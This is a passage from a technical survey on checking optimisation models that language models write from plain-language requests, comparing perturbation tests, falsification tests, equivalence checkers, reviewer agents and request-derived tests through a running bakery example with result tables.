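The last three models are also wrong, but they respond correctly to the school's order. Changing other numbers exposes two of them. With no oven hours, the bakery can't bake the school's loaves, so the problem should be infeasible, but the model without an oven limit still returns 800. If the cost of a batch of cakes drops to almost nothing, the profit should jump, but the revenue model still returns 1,750. The wrong cake profit is harder to expose, because a model that multiplies the right number by ten still responds to every change in the right direction.

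### How ReLoop applies the idea

ReLoop, Lian and colleagues' system, automates such tests. A language model reads the request and lists up to ten constraints that the formal model should contain, along with the numbers they use. ReLoop then makes an extreme change to each number and reruns the program. It cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value, multiplies a demand by 100 and cuts any other number to a hundredth.

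If the problem becomes infeasible, ReLoop concludes that the constraint is present. Otherwise it calculates the relative change in the optimal value,

r = |z_new − z| / |z|

where z is the value before the change and z_new the value after it. ReLoop treats the result as follows:

- r below 5%: the constraint is probably missing, and the language model gets a warning and tries to repair the program
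- r from 5% to 30%: the result is uncertain and doesn't trigger a repair
- r of 30% or more: the constraint is present

The objective test works the same way, with the same thresholds, on up to ten costs and revenues. ReLoop cuts a cost to a thousandth of its value or multiplies a revenue by 100. In the bakery example, cutting the cost of a batch of cakes from 60 to 0.06 raises the correct model's profit from 700 to about 1,549, so r is 121% and the cost passes the test. The revenue model's result doesn't change, so ReLoop gives a warning.

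These tests measure the size of a response but not its direction. Suppose the language model has reversed the school's order. When ReLoop multiplies the 10 by 100, the value rises from 650 to 700. ReLoop treats this 7.7% change as uncertain and makes no repair, although the direction alone would have proved the model wrong.

Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the list of constraints has the same weakness as self-review, because the language model that wrote the program also writes the list. If the model overlooks the school's order both times, ReLoop will not test for that order.

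*OptiLoop* (2026) extends the idea to several generated models that have to coordinate. It uses the signals from that coordination to check and repair each model, instead of testing it only in isolation. For example, if a coordinator raises the price of shared delivery vans, a branch's model shouldn't return a plan that uses more of them.

### What each component added

Lian and colleagues added ReLoop's components one at a time. The table shows the share of problems with the right value after each addition.

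| Components in use | RetailOpt-190, Claude Opus 4.6 | RetailOpt-190, DeepSeek-V3.2 | MAMO-ComplexLP, Claude Opus 4.6 | MAMO-ComplexLP, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 22.6% | 0.5% | 70.4% | 60.1% |
| + step-by-step instructions | 31.1% | 3.7% | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| + repair after crashes and infeasible results | 31.1% | 5.8% | 75.4% | 60.6% |
| + tests with changed numbers | 31.1% | 5.8% | 79.8% | 62.6% |

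The tests were the most useful addition for Claude on MAMO-ComplexLP, where they led to 11 corrections but made two correct answers wrong. On RetailOpt-190 they didn't improve either model's accuracy. According to the paper, this is because errors on the shorter problems tend to be local, like a missing constraint or cost, while most of the remaining errors on RetailOpt-190 affect the whole structure. A program with the wrong structure can still respond plausibly to every change. For example, if a program treats five warehouses as one, its costs will still rise when storage shrinks.

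### Why thresholds raise false alarms

Even an extreme change to the number in a correct constraint can leave the answer the same. Suppose the bakery's request also mentions a warehouse with room for 1,000,000 batches, and the language model includes this limit correctly. ReLoop cuts the limit to 1,000. The staff can bake only 30 batches, so the best profit is still 700 and r is zero. ReLoop then warns that the storage limit is probably missing, and the language model tries to repair the program even though it is correct.

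Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the size of the response can't distinguish a missing limit from one too loose to affect the solution. Li and Hai (2026) prove in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* that for any threshold above zero, there are correct models that a test like ReLoop's always flags. With a threshold of zero, the test never flags anything.

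Another group's test of ReLoop provides some further evidence. *ORSMT* uses exact logical checks to compare each program with the formal model that the same language model wrote. ReLoop's changed-number tests reached a decision on only 803 of 18,204 outputs. They flagged 324 of the 375 decided outputs in which the program and the formal model disagreed, or 86%. But they also flagged 369 outputs in which the two matched, which is at least 86% of the matching decided outputs, since there were at most 428 of these.

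Some of the 369 flags may have been correct, because a program and its formal model can match while both leave out the same constraint. The programs also came from Qwen2.5 models, which are old and often wrong. Still, the flags were almost useless for finding programs that didn't match their formal models.

### Tests that a correct model always passes

Li and Hai published their alternative in July 2026. They designed tests that a faithful model always passes, so any failure proves there is an error. They call the method falsification because it can prove a model wrong but never right.

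The method starts by labelling every number in the request with one of six types: a capacity, a requirement, a rate, a cost, a reward or a ratio. A rate is an amount per unit, such as two oven hours per batch of cakes. In the bakery problem, the 40 oven hours and 30 labour hours are capacities, and the school's 10 batches are a requirement. The definitions assume that the model uses each number as it stands, so suppose the owner had stated the profits of 20 and 30 directly, which would make them rewards. The labels also record which product each number belongs to and whether the goal is to maximise or minimise.

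A model is faithful to these labels if each number appears only where its label implies. For example, a requirement must be the lower limit in a single constraint. The table shows five of the main tests on the correct bakery model. The last test assumes whole batches.

| Test | Example of a change | What a faithful model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a limit | Raise the school's order from 10 to 25 | Return no higher profit (700 → 650) |
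| Direction of a coefficient | Raise the profit on cakes from 30 to 35 | Return no lower profit (700 → 750) |
| Diminishing returns | Try 40, 50 and 60 oven hours | Return a middle value at least as high as the average of the other two (700, 800, 800) |
| Impossible limit | Cut the oven hours to 0 | Become infeasible |
| Priced-out product | Raise the oven time for a batch of cakes to 1,000 hours | Return the same profit as with no cakes (600) |

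The first two tests have short proofs that don't depend on the other constraints. Every plan that meets an order of 25 also meets an order of 10, so raising the order can only remove plans, and the best plan in the smaller set can't beat the best plan in the larger one. The bakery can't bake a negative number of cakes, so a higher profit on cakes makes every plan worth at least as much as before.

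The impossible-limit test also needs a trusted version of the problem, which the method solves first to confirm that the change makes the problem infeasible. If the storage limit drops to 0, the bakery can't supply the school, so a model that contains the limit must become infeasible. A model without the limit still returns 700 and fails the test. If the limit were changed to 1,000 instead, the trusted version would still have a solution, so the method wouldn't run the test and couldn't raise a false alarm.

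Another test applies only when the goal is to minimise costs. If every requirement is set to zero, the best plan is usually to do nothing, which must cost zero. The method first checks that doing nothing would be allowed. If the model returns a positive cost, it may have maximised the cost or included a charge that doesn't belong.

The exchange test swaps all the numbers of two interchangeable items. Suppose a company has to deliver 100 crates. Van A carries 10 crates per trip for 20, and van B carries 20 per trip for 30. The cheapest plan is five trips with van B, for a total of 150. If the vans swap numbers, the cheapest plan uses van A instead, but it still costs 150. Suppose the goal extracted by the language model wrongly multiplies van A's cost by ten. The original problem still gives 150, because the plan doesn't use van A. After the swap, five trips with van A would cost 1,500, so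 the cheapest plan becomes ten trips with van B, for 200. The totals before and after the swap should match, so the difference between 150 and 200 reveals the error.

A separate group of tests checks the program's connection to the solver. For instance, tripling the whole objective must triple the reported optimum. These tests can catch a program that prints the wrong figure, but they do not detect a misread goal.

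The guarantee holds for exact arithmetic, but the software allows for small rounding errors and has to use a finite number in the priced-out test. Li and Hai show that a correct model can fail the test if the costs in a problem differ by an extreme factor, and that larger test numbers fix this.

### Errors that no such test can detect

Li and Hai also prove that their tests cannot detect certain errors. One such error is multiplying the whole objective by a positive number, which leaves all the comparisons the same. Missing this error is harmless because the best plan stays the same too.

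The tests also miss an extra constraint that has no effect at any of the tested numbers. An invented limit of 500 batches of cakes would pass if no test allowed the bakery to make that many. The limit would cause errors only if the bakery grew, so the tests are reliable only for the range of numbers they cover.

A wrong factor on a single number is more serious. If the model uses a profit of 300 on cakes instead of the stated 30, it behaves like a correct model for a bakery whose cakes earn 300. Raising the profit still raises the result, and the model passes every other test of a single number. The exchange test can reveal the error only if the problem includes an interchangeable item. The bakery's loaves and cakes aren't interchangeable, because the school orders only loaves. The tests therefore miss an error that costs the bakery 50 a week.

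In problems that maximise a reward, the priced-out test can't work by setting a product's reward to zero, because the product may still be useful for something else. A shop may sell printers at no profit because customers then buy ink. Banning the printers would lose the ink sales too, so a correct model can return different values for "no reward" and "no printers". The test can still use rates, such as the oven time each cake needs.

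### Results on correct and faulty models

Li and Hai took 326 correct models from the expert annotations of NL4Opt. Their tests flagged none of these models, while their own version of ReLoop's threshold test flagged 54.9%. They then planted 6,947 single errors in the correct models. The table's "without a reference" column gives the results when the method has no trusted version of the problem and must rely on the suspect model itself.

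| Planted error | Flagged with a reference | Flagged without a reference | Flagged by the threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed constraint | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Missing constraint | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Missing objective term | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Maximising and minimising confused | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
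| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

The tests with a reference caught 56.1% of errors across the first five kinds, which the paper treats as the core set. The paper's other headline figure, 70.0%, comes from a different set of 1,515 errors, for which the conditions of the relevant test were shown to hold. That set includes missing constraints and missing objective terms, but not reversed constraints or confusion between maximising and minimising. The rate was 23.5% for errors of the same kinds where the conditions didn't hold. The method caught all 270 cases in which it could confirm that a missing constraint should make the problem infeasible.

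The threshold test caught more errors of most kinds, but it also flagged 54.9% of the correct models. It flagged a similar share (56.4%) of the models that confused maximising and minimising, so a flag is almost no evidence of that error.

The tests can also catch errors that don't affect the optimal value. Among the planted errors of kinds that the method can in principle detect, 1,321 left the value unchanged, and the tests caught 40.4% of these. The tests take only about 25 solver calls and 0.014 seconds per model.

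False alarms matter more when fewer models are wrong. On EfficientOpt, 338 of 4,602 "optimal" results (7.3%) were wrong. If the threshold test caught about 74% of these, as it did for the core set in the table, it would flag about 249 wrong results. If it also flagged 54.9% of the correct results, it would raise about 2,341 false alarms, so about nine in ten flags would be mistaken. Automatic repair would then risk breaking far more correct models than it could fix.

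Li and Hai measured one form of this damage on MAMO-EasyLP. Qwen2.5-7B wrote up to eight usable programs for each problem, and the system chose the most common answer, which was correct for 43.6% of the problems. When the system first discarded every program that failed the threshold test, accuracy fell to 29.8% because the test removed so many correct programs. When it instead discarded programs that failed the new tests, accuracy was 42.4%, about the same as with no filter.

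A test with many false alarms can still be worthwhile when most models are wrong and a person reviews each flag. According to the paper's cost calculation for Qwen2.5-7B's programs, the threshold test is the cheaper option when using a wrong model costs at least 1.75 times as much as reviewing a flag. Many wrong plans would cost far more than that. A failure in one of the new tests also points to a particular number, which makes the review easier, but the calculation leaves this advantage out.

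### When the language model labels the numbers

The absence of false alarms depends on correct labels, which came from the expert annotations. For a new request, a language model has to supply the labels, so the guarantee holds only if they match the request.

Suppose the language model mislabels the two oven hours needed per batch of cakes as a capacity. The test raises this number from 2 to 3 and passes only if the profit stays the same or rises, since extra capacity can't reduce profit. But the change makes each batch take longer, so the profit falls from 700 to 650 and the test flags a correct optimisation model as wrong.

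A wrong label can also hide an error. If the language model misreads "at least 10 batches" as "at most 10", it may label the 10 as a capacity and then write x ≤ 10. Raising the limit to 25 increases the profit from 650 to 700, as it should for a capacity. The label matches the constraint, so the test passes, even though the school may get too little bread.

Li and Hai tried the full process on NL4Opt problems, with Qwen2.5-7B both labelling the numbers and writing the models. The tests flagged 155 of the 562 models that returned the right value. The researchers then compared all 155 with the requests, using a language model for a first pass and human reviewers for the doubtful cases and a sample of the rest:

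- In 5 cases (3.2%), the flag identified a real error that the matching value had hidden.
- In 31 cases (20.0%), the model was wrong, but the flag pointed to a different problem, caused by a bad label.
- In 119 cases (76.8%), the model was faithful and only the labels were wrong.

The tests flagged 27.6% of the models with the right value and 27.6% of those with a wrong one, so in this trial a flag gave no information about whether the value was right.

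A simple filter skips the direction and diminishing-returns tests for a number unless the model uses that number in the role its label implies. It skips them for the two oven hours, for example, because the label implies a limit but the model uses the number as a coefficient. With the filter, flags on models with the right value fell from 155 to 13, but the share of wrong-valued models that the tests caught also fell, from 27.6% to 15.9%. A stronger language model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, produced fewer disagreements. The filtered tests flagged only one of its NL4Opt models, nearly all of which had the right value.

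The lack of a trusted version is a separate problem. Even with correct labels, it lowered detection from 44.5% to 29.2% across all the planted errors. Without a trusted version, the tests could not catch any missing constraints, because a model that omits the school's order is still consistent with itself. The system's one safeguard against this is to reject any model that never uses one of the labelled numbers. This could catch a missing order if the language model had labelled the 10, but some constraints have no number of their own to check.

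Li and Hai give an example in which a chain of bakeries chooses which of three depots to operate. The cheapest correct plan costs 2,760 and operates two depots, including Brook, which costs 610 a week to run. When they deleted the constraint that Brook can ship only if it is operating, the cost fell to 2,150, because the plan shipped goods from Brook without paying to run it. The tests missed this error, but they detected a swap between Brook's capacity and one store's requirement and identified both numbers. The threshold test gave four warnings about the correct model, including one about the unused capacity of the closed depot.

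### How many wrong models remain

Passing a test makes a model more likely to be right, but how likely depends on how many models were wrong beforehand. If a share w of the models is wrong and the test catches a share d of the errors without false alarms, the share of wrong models among those that pass is

w(1 − d) / (1 − wd)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a test that catches 56.1% of errors were applied to the 4,602 "optimal" results on EfficientOpt, 338 of which were wrong. It would catch about 190 of the wrong results and leave about 148, or 3.4% of the 4,412 results that passed. RetailOpt-190 is much harder, and 68.9% of Claude Opus 4.6's solutions were still wrong after ReLoop's checks. About 49% of the models that passed the same test there would be wrong.

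The table adds two lower detection rates from Li and Hai. The 29% rate, calculated from the earlier table, is for the core set of planted errors without a trusted version. The 15.9% rate is for Qwen2.5-7B's own errors with the filter. All rows assume no false alarms.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong after the test, if 7.3% were wrong at first | Wrong after the test, if 68.9% were wrong at first |
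|---|---|---|
| 56.1% | 3.4% | 49% |
| 29% | 5.3% | 61% |
| 15.9% | 6.2% | 65% |

The lower rows are probably closer to what a user with a new request would get, since that user has no trusted version of the problem. Even those rows may overstate how many errors the test would catch on hard problems. The 56.1% and 29% come from single errors planted in short linear programmes, whereas many errors on EfficientOpt involve extra variables and links that don't correspond to any number in the request. The errors on RetailOpt-190 went undetected in an earlier round of changed-number tests. Lian and colleagues attribute most of them to models that are wrong as a whole but internally consistent, and a test that catches half of all planted errors may catch very few of these.

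## Checking by comparison, review and questions to people

Tests with changed numbers miss a cake profit entered as 300 when the owner said 30, but comparing the model with a correct one reveals the error. The comparison must not count differences that don't affect the meaning as errors, since two modellers can write the bakery's problem in ways that look unrelated but are equivalent.

### When two models describe the same problem

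Comparing the text of two models is too strict. Suppose one modeller uses x for batches of loaves and y for batches of cakes, as before, while another uses t for the total number of batches and y for cakes. The second modeller writes:

- maximise 20t + 10y
- subject to t + y ≤ 40 (oven)
- t ≤ 30 (labour)
- t − y ≥ 10 (school)
- y ≥ 0 (no negative cakes)

The number of batches of loaves is t − y, so this is the same problem. Its best plan, t = 30 and y = 10, is again 20 batches of loaves and 10 of cakes. In *SOVER*, Bhattacharyya and Baranwal (2026) tried exact text matching on 243 pairs of models related by such a substitution, and it matched none of them.

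Comparing optimal values can miss errors, because the bakery model returns 700 even without the school's order. It can also reject a correct model. In one of Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's examples, a company needs 100 units of material and can buy up to 60 at 4 dollars each and the rest at 6. A model in dollars gives a minimum of 480 and a model in cents gives 48,000, so a comparison of values would reject the second even though both recommend the same purchase.

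### Mapping plans and matching graphs

Zhai, Lawless and colleagues (2025), in *EQUIVAMAP*, compare plans instead of values. They count a model M′ as equivalent to a reference M if there is a mapping f, quick to compute, such that

p is optimal for M′ ⇒ f(p) is optimal for M

A language model reads both formal models and proposes a function f that converts plans in the second model into plans in the first. For the two bakery models, it should propose f(t, y) = (t − y, y). The system solves the second model, converts its best plan from (30, 10) to (20, 10), and checks that the converted plan is feasible and optimal in the first. The check gives the same result if the two models use different currencies.

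This check covers only one set of data. At today's prices, the model without the school's order passes, because its best plan is also (20, 10). The check also fails if the language model proposes a bad mapping, or if no linear mapping exists. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal reran the method on 2,178 pairs and got the right verdict for 88.8%. In *FLARE*, Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026) tested their own version on 54 harder pairs, with Claude Opus 5 proposing the mappings. Their version was right for 81.5% of the pairs, slightly less than a plain comparison of optimal values (83.3%).

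*ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares models without solving them. It turns each model into a graph with a node for every variable and constraint, and a line from each variable to the constraints it appears in. In the bakery's graph, the oven node carries the limit 40 and has lines to x, labelled 1, and y, labelled 2. The school node has a line only to x. Two models match if renaming and reordering alone can turn one graph into the other. A missing school order shows up as a missing node, even though the optimal value is unchanged.

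To compare large graphs quickly, the software gives each node a colour based on its own numbers, then repeatedly recolours it according to its neighbours' colours. If the two graphs end up with different numbers of nodes of any colour, the models differ. Different models can still have equal counts when a problem has many interchangeable parts, such as identical boxes to pack. Wang and colleagues proved that the test is reliable under a condition that software can check. Once the nodes with a unique colour are set aside, the rest must divide into groups that have no lines between them and each contain every remaining colour once. *Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling*, the later conference version, limits the guarantee to models that meet this condition.

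ORGEval gave consistent verdicts on five random sets of data for every model tested. Comparing optimal values was impossible for more than 60% of the models because the random data made the problems infeasible. ORGEval took about 32 seconds on average for problems so large that no solver has solved them.

ORGEval's verdicts can be consistent but too strict. It would reject the bakery model that uses t and the purchase model in cents. Wang and colleagues chose this strictness deliberately, arguing that even a harmless extra variable changes the physical meaning that the text specifies. So although a match is strong evidence that the language model read the request correctly, a rejection is weak evidence that it misread it.

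### Separate questions instead of one verdict

*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) replaces the single verdict with seven relations. Two preliminary ones cover whether the program exports a readable model and whether its variables can be matched with the reference's. The other five concern the feasible plans (with a separate version for models that have extra variables), the ranking of plans, the optimal value and the set of best plans. The table applies four of these relations to the bakery.

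| What the language model wrote | Same feasible plans | Same ranking | Same optimal value | Same best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole objective multiplied by 100 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No school order | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cake profit of 35 instead of 30 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Profits of 10 and 40 instead of 20 and 30 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Revenue instead of profit | Yes | No | No | No |

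Only the first of these models is safe to reuse with new data. The next two return the right plan today but could return a wrong one when prices change.

The system backs each decision with evidence that another program can check. Suppose a generated model contains an extra constraint, 2x + 3y ≤ 70. Adding the oven and labour constraints gives this inequality, which proves that the extra constraint excludes no plan that those two allow. One plan is enough to prove that two models differ. For example, the plan (0, 20) satisfies the model that omits the school's order but not the correct model. When the system finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it reports "unknown".

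Zhu and Xu gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B two descriptions of each of 173 problems. The three language models produced 686 readable models, of which 109 (16%) provably differed from the reference in at least one relation. Some of these differences may be harmless, such as an objective expressed in another unit. But the system may have missed many errors, because it matched the variables of 571 models and could determine for only 246 of them whether the feasible plans were the same.

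The study is also mild evidence for comparing optimal values, which produced no false acceptances. However, only 13 models had provably different feasible plans, so there were few opportunities for one. Zhu and Xu's own version of the ORGEval graph test rejected 51 models with provably identical feasible plans. Some of these could have had a wrong objective, but the test rejected at least one model for which every applicable relation held.

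### Proofs for every plan and for all data

If two models allow the same plans and rank them in the same order, they must have the same best plans. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's system, SOVER, tests these two conditions directly. Let C_A(p) mean that model A allows plan p, and let O_A(p) be the value of p in A, with matching definitions for model B. The conditions are:

- C_A(p) ⇔ C_B(p) for every plan p
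- O_A(p) ≤ O_A(q) ⇔ O_B(p) ≤ O_B(q) for all feasible plans p and q

A language model proposes how the variables correspond. A logic solver called Z3 then searches for a counterexample to each condition. If Z3 proves that none exists, the result holds for every plan, not only the current best one.

SOVER correctly classified 2,173 of 2,178 pairs, while EquivaMap scored 88.8% on the same set. In 243 of these pairs, one model lacked a constraint that had no effect on the observed optimum, and SOVER detected the omission in 241. It also correctly classified 149 of 150 nonlinear pairs. In such a pair, one model might use a water tank's radius as a variable and the other its volume. For nonlinear problems, the guarantee allows a small numerical tolerance.

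SOVER's proofs apply to models of a fixed size. The software writes out every variable for a particular number of products or periods, so a proof for two products doesn't cover three. Proofs for industrial models with thousands of whole-number variables could also take far too long.

Robbins and colleagues' system, FLARE, is designed to produce proofs that hold for any data. A language model translates both optimisation models into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and tries to write the proof. The proof needs a mapping in each direction that turns every feasible plan for one model into a feasible plan for the other, and a formula that converts one objective into the other without changing how the plans rank. For the two bakery models, the mappings are (x, y) → (x + y, y) and (t, y) → (t − y, y). If the proof uses symbols instead of the numbers 40, 30 and 10, it holds for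 any oven, staff or school order.

EvoCut, an earlier AI system, writes constraints that are supposed to speed up the solver without excluding any valid answer. For the travelling salesman problem, it proposed a constraint that forbids a loop of three cities including the first. This is harmless when there are more than three cities, because such a loop would leave some out, but with exactly three it forbids every possible tour. Robbins and colleagues found five invalid constraints from EvoCut and four invalid rewrites from another project.

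FLARE was right about all 54 of the harder pairs. On average, each pair took about seven minutes and cost $1.18. When FLARE fails to find a proof, the result is inconclusive. Accuracy fell to 79.6% when DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced Claude Opus 5, and missing proofs were a prominent cause. Translating the models into Lean is also a form of goal extraction, so a misreading there would produce a valid proof about the wrong models. A doctoral student checked all 109 translations in the benchmark line by line and found no errors. A fixed translation program would remove the risk of misreading.

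A cheaper version gives the language model the definition and asks whether the two models meet it. Claude Opus 5 was also right about all 54 pairs this way, for about five cents each, though this version provides no proof. Its accuracy depended on a complete list of assumptions, since unstated assumptions can cause errors in a check as well as in a formulation. When the prompt omitted the unstated assumptions and let the language model add its own, accuracy fell to 93.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 75.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

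The next table covers three versions of the bakery model. The methods that return a single verdict should accept the first two and reject the third.

| Method | Model using t | Profit in cents | No school order | What the verdict covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | The wording only |
| Equal optimal value | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | One set of data |
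| EquivaMap | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | The best plan for one set of data |
| ORGEval | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | One set of data at a time, repeated on random data |
| SOVER | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Every plan, for a model of fixed size |
| FLARE | Accepts | Accepts | Finds no proof | All data |

### When there is no reference model

Each of these methods needs a second formal model. Benchmarks include one, and a company that wants a faster version of a model it trusts already has one, but the bakery's owner has only a request. Even a perfect proof would show only that the two models agree, and both could be misreadings of the request.

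One substitute is to have two language models write formal models separately and then compare them. How much their agreement proves depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each language model writes a faithful formal model for 80% of requests. If their errors are independent and they never write the same wrong model, they agree on 64% of requests, and every formal model they agree on is faithful. If half of each one's errors instead come from wording that misleads both in the same way, they agree on about 81% of requests, but about 12% of the formal models they agree on are wrong.

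The second case seems closer to reality. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* describes an audit in which all three language models often failed on the same problems. Language models from different companies may share fewer tendencies than two copies of the same model, but they still receive the same ambiguous sentence.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two models provably differ, at least one is wrong or the request has two readings. The system can also turn the counterexample into a question that the owner can answer without reading any mathematics. For example, if one model allows the plan (0, 20) and the other doesn't, the system can ask whether a week with 20 batches of cakes and no loaves would be acceptable.

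### Turning the code back into sentences

A language model can also review a formal model without a reference. *SAC-Opt* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) first extracts a list of statements from the request, one for the objective and one for each constraint. The language model writes code for each statement and, in a separate step, describes in words what each piece of code does. The system compares each description with the original statement and, if they differ, rewrites only that piece of code, for up to five rounds.

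For the bakery, one statement would be "the school gets at least 10 batches of loaves". If the code contains x ≤ 10, the description should read "at most 10 batches", and the mismatch triggers a correction. The comparison doesn't use the solver, so it can find errors that cause no crash or warning.

Across seven benchmarks with GPT-4o, SAC-Opt was on average 7.7 percentage points more accurate than the best rival method on each. The comparison step accounts for much of this gain. Without it, average accuracy fell from 81.2% to 72.6%, whereas removing the repair of crashing code lowered it only to 77.7%.

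How the sentences are compared also matters. Zhang and colleagues tried a method that takes less compute, which measures how similar two sentences are and accepts any pair that scores above a threshold. Average accuracy was 74.2%, hardly better than with no comparison, probably because phrases such as "at least 10 batches" and "at most 10 batches" have very similar wording but opposite meanings.

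SAC-Opt's main weakness is that it compares the code with the extracted statements, not with the request. If the language model has already turned "at least 10" into "exactly 10", the statement, the code and the description will all match. To catch this error, SAC-Opt would also need to check the list of statements against the request. *TriVAL* (2026) makes a related criticism, that existing checkers examine only certain points or the finished model, which makes it hard for them to stop an early misreading from spreading.

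### Reviewers that look for errors

The detector built by Li and colleagues reads the original request, the formal model and the code. A coordinating agent decides which parts need attention and sends them to up to four specialists, one for each family in the researchers' list of error types. The specialists can ask each other for a second opinion. A fixed procedure then removes duplicates, ranks the findings and drops weak ones. If none remain, the detector reports nothing.

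Li and colleagues compared this system, OptArgus, with a single agent that did the whole review in one step. Both used DeepSeek-V3.2 and the same list of error types.

| Test | Single agent | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Silent on correct models (484 cases) | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| First finding names the right family of planted error (1,266 cases) | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| First finding names the exact type of planted error | 33.9% | 40.3% |
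| F1 for detecting faulty outputs (6,292 real outputs) | 0.521 | 0.617 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are faulty, with recall, the share of faulty outputs that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.617 would mean that about 38% of the flags were false and the detector missed about 38% of the faulty outputs. OptArgus was better at finding constraint errors (0.579) than implementation errors (0.431). The researchers designed the baseline themselves because no comparable detector existed, so the results show the benefit of dividing the work but not an advantage over an established tool.

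The drop in false alarms is the most useful improvement, but it may not be enough for automatic repair. If OptArgus flagged 14.7% of the correct "optimal" results on EfficientOpt and caught every wrong one, about two in three of its flags would be mistaken. For the single agent, nearly nine in ten would be. These estimates assume that the detector flags correct models written by language models at the same rate as the expert-checked ones in the test.

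### Tests written from the request

Software engineers often check a program by running it on cases with known requirements. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi, 2025) applies this idea to optimisation. One agent defines the form of the answer in business terms, such as batches of loaves, batches of cakes and profit. Another uses the request to write tests in those terms. A test for the bakery might require that the plan supplies the school, or that raising the order never raises the profit.

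The test writer doesn't see the formal model, and the tests don't depend on its variables, so the same tests can check both the version with x and the version with t. A third agent writes its own model to try out the tests. The system repeats the process until this model passes or the attempts run out.

To check the tests, a fourth agent plants a fault in the model, such as by changing a limit from 8 to 7. Good tests should then fail. In an experiment on about 100 textbook problems, the tests caught 76% of the faults when OpenAI's o1-preview filled every role and 69% when the weaker GPT-4o wrote the model.

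Zadorojniy and colleagues prove that if the best plan meets d of the m constraints exactly, and the tests detect every change to those d constraints, then the tests catch a randomly placed fault with probability at least d/m. For the bakery, the best plan reaches the oven and labour limits exactly, so d/m is 2/4. Changing the school's order from 10 to 12 might go unnoticed, because the plan already includes 20 batches of loaves. Tests with other prices or a larger order could still catch it.

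The researchers also ran the tests on nine models that GPT-4o had written in a separate run of the system. Seven were correct. Of the other two, one had a reversed inequality and one allowed fractions where the answer had to be a whole number. The tests rejected both wrong models, but also two of the seven correct ones. Nine cases are too few for a reliable error rate, particularly as the researchers had picked problems where the answers differed from the recorded ones.

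*VeriSimpl* (2026) questions whether such tests can work for large problems. A reliable test case needs a feasible or optimal answer, and finding one can be as hard as solving the original problem. The paper instead proposes using the solver to ask simplified questions about the model. Tests like "the school gets its bread" avoid part of this difficulty, because checking a plan against a rule is easy even when finding the best plan is hard.

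### Reducing shared blind spots

Shared misreadings also weaken these checks. In Zadorojniy and colleagues' experiment, the system kept trying until a model passed the tests or the attempts ran out, but about 10 of the 97 models written to try out the tests were wrong. Some of these may have passed tests that came from the same misreading.

*Opt-Verifier* (2026) reports that language models can find errors in solver code but hardly any in the formal model. In its example, a language model formulating the problem of sending as much flow as possible through a network left out the rule that whatever enters a junction must also leave it. The language model identified the problem as maximum flow, a standard problem, and included the rule when asked to write out the standard version. A different question can therefore bring out a missing rule, but copying from a standard problem can also add rules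 that don't apply, as in the Travelling Purchaser problem.

Another way to make the reviewer more independent is to give it different information. In SAC-Opt, the language model describes the code from the code itself, which makes it harder to repeat the request and overlook a reversed sign. In Zadorojniy and colleagues' system, the test writer works from the request, so it can't copy an assumption from the formal model. Neither arrangement helps if the request is misleading. If the owner wrote "10 batches for the school" and meant "at least 10", only the owner can confirm that.

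### What to show the person who asked

*VeriSimpl* notes that when a generated program runs without errors, the user has to do all the checking. Most users can't do this by reading the code. *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (2024) recommends expert validation before critical use, but a small bakery has no such expert. A useful summary has to let the bakery's owner check the model using what they know about bread and schools.

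The owner should first see the objective in plain words. "Maximise weekly profit" isn't specific enough, because a language model could write that sentence from the request even if the code maximises revenue. The summary should come from the formula in the code, for example "Each batch of loaves counts for 20 and each batch of cakes for 30." An owner who reads 40 and 90 instead may recognise the selling price of the loaves and see that the code hasn't subtracted any costs. For a formula this simple, an ordinary program can fill in the sentence without a language model interpreting the formula.

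Next come the assumptions, with the effect of each one. For the bakery, the list might read:

- "Every batch will sell. If you can sell only eight batches of cakes, the profit falls from 700 to 680."
- "The school takes at least 10 batches. If it takes exactly 10 and the shop sells no loaves, the plan changes."
- "You can bake part of a batch. If you can't, the plan stays the same."

The owner can use each assumption's effect on the plan to decide where to look first. An assumption that leaves the plan unchanged can go at the end of the list, though it may become important when the data changes.

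The owner should also see a sample plan with its consequences. "Bake 20 batches of loaves and 10 of cakes" is more helpful if the owner also learns that the school gets its 10 batches, another 10 are left for the shop, and the oven and the staff have no spare time. Showing the consequences would expose the plan without an oven limit, because the oven would have to run for 50 hours. Drossman and colleagues' simulated users also did better when they could react to proposals.

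A single plan can still look right when the model is wrong, so it helps to also compute the smallest and largest amount of each product that the model allows. For the bakery, this takes only four extra solver runs and doesn't require a reference.

| What the language model wrote | Value per batch (loaves, cakes) | Plan | Loaves allowed | Cakes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct model | 20, 30 | (20, 10) | 10 to 30 | 0 to 15 |
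| Revenue instead of profit | 40, 90 | (10, 15) | 10 to 30 | 0 to 15 |
| A cake profit of 300 instead of 30 | 20, 300 | (10, 15) | 10 to 30 | 0 to 15 |
| No school order | 20, 30 | (20, 10) | 0 to 30 | 0 to 20 |
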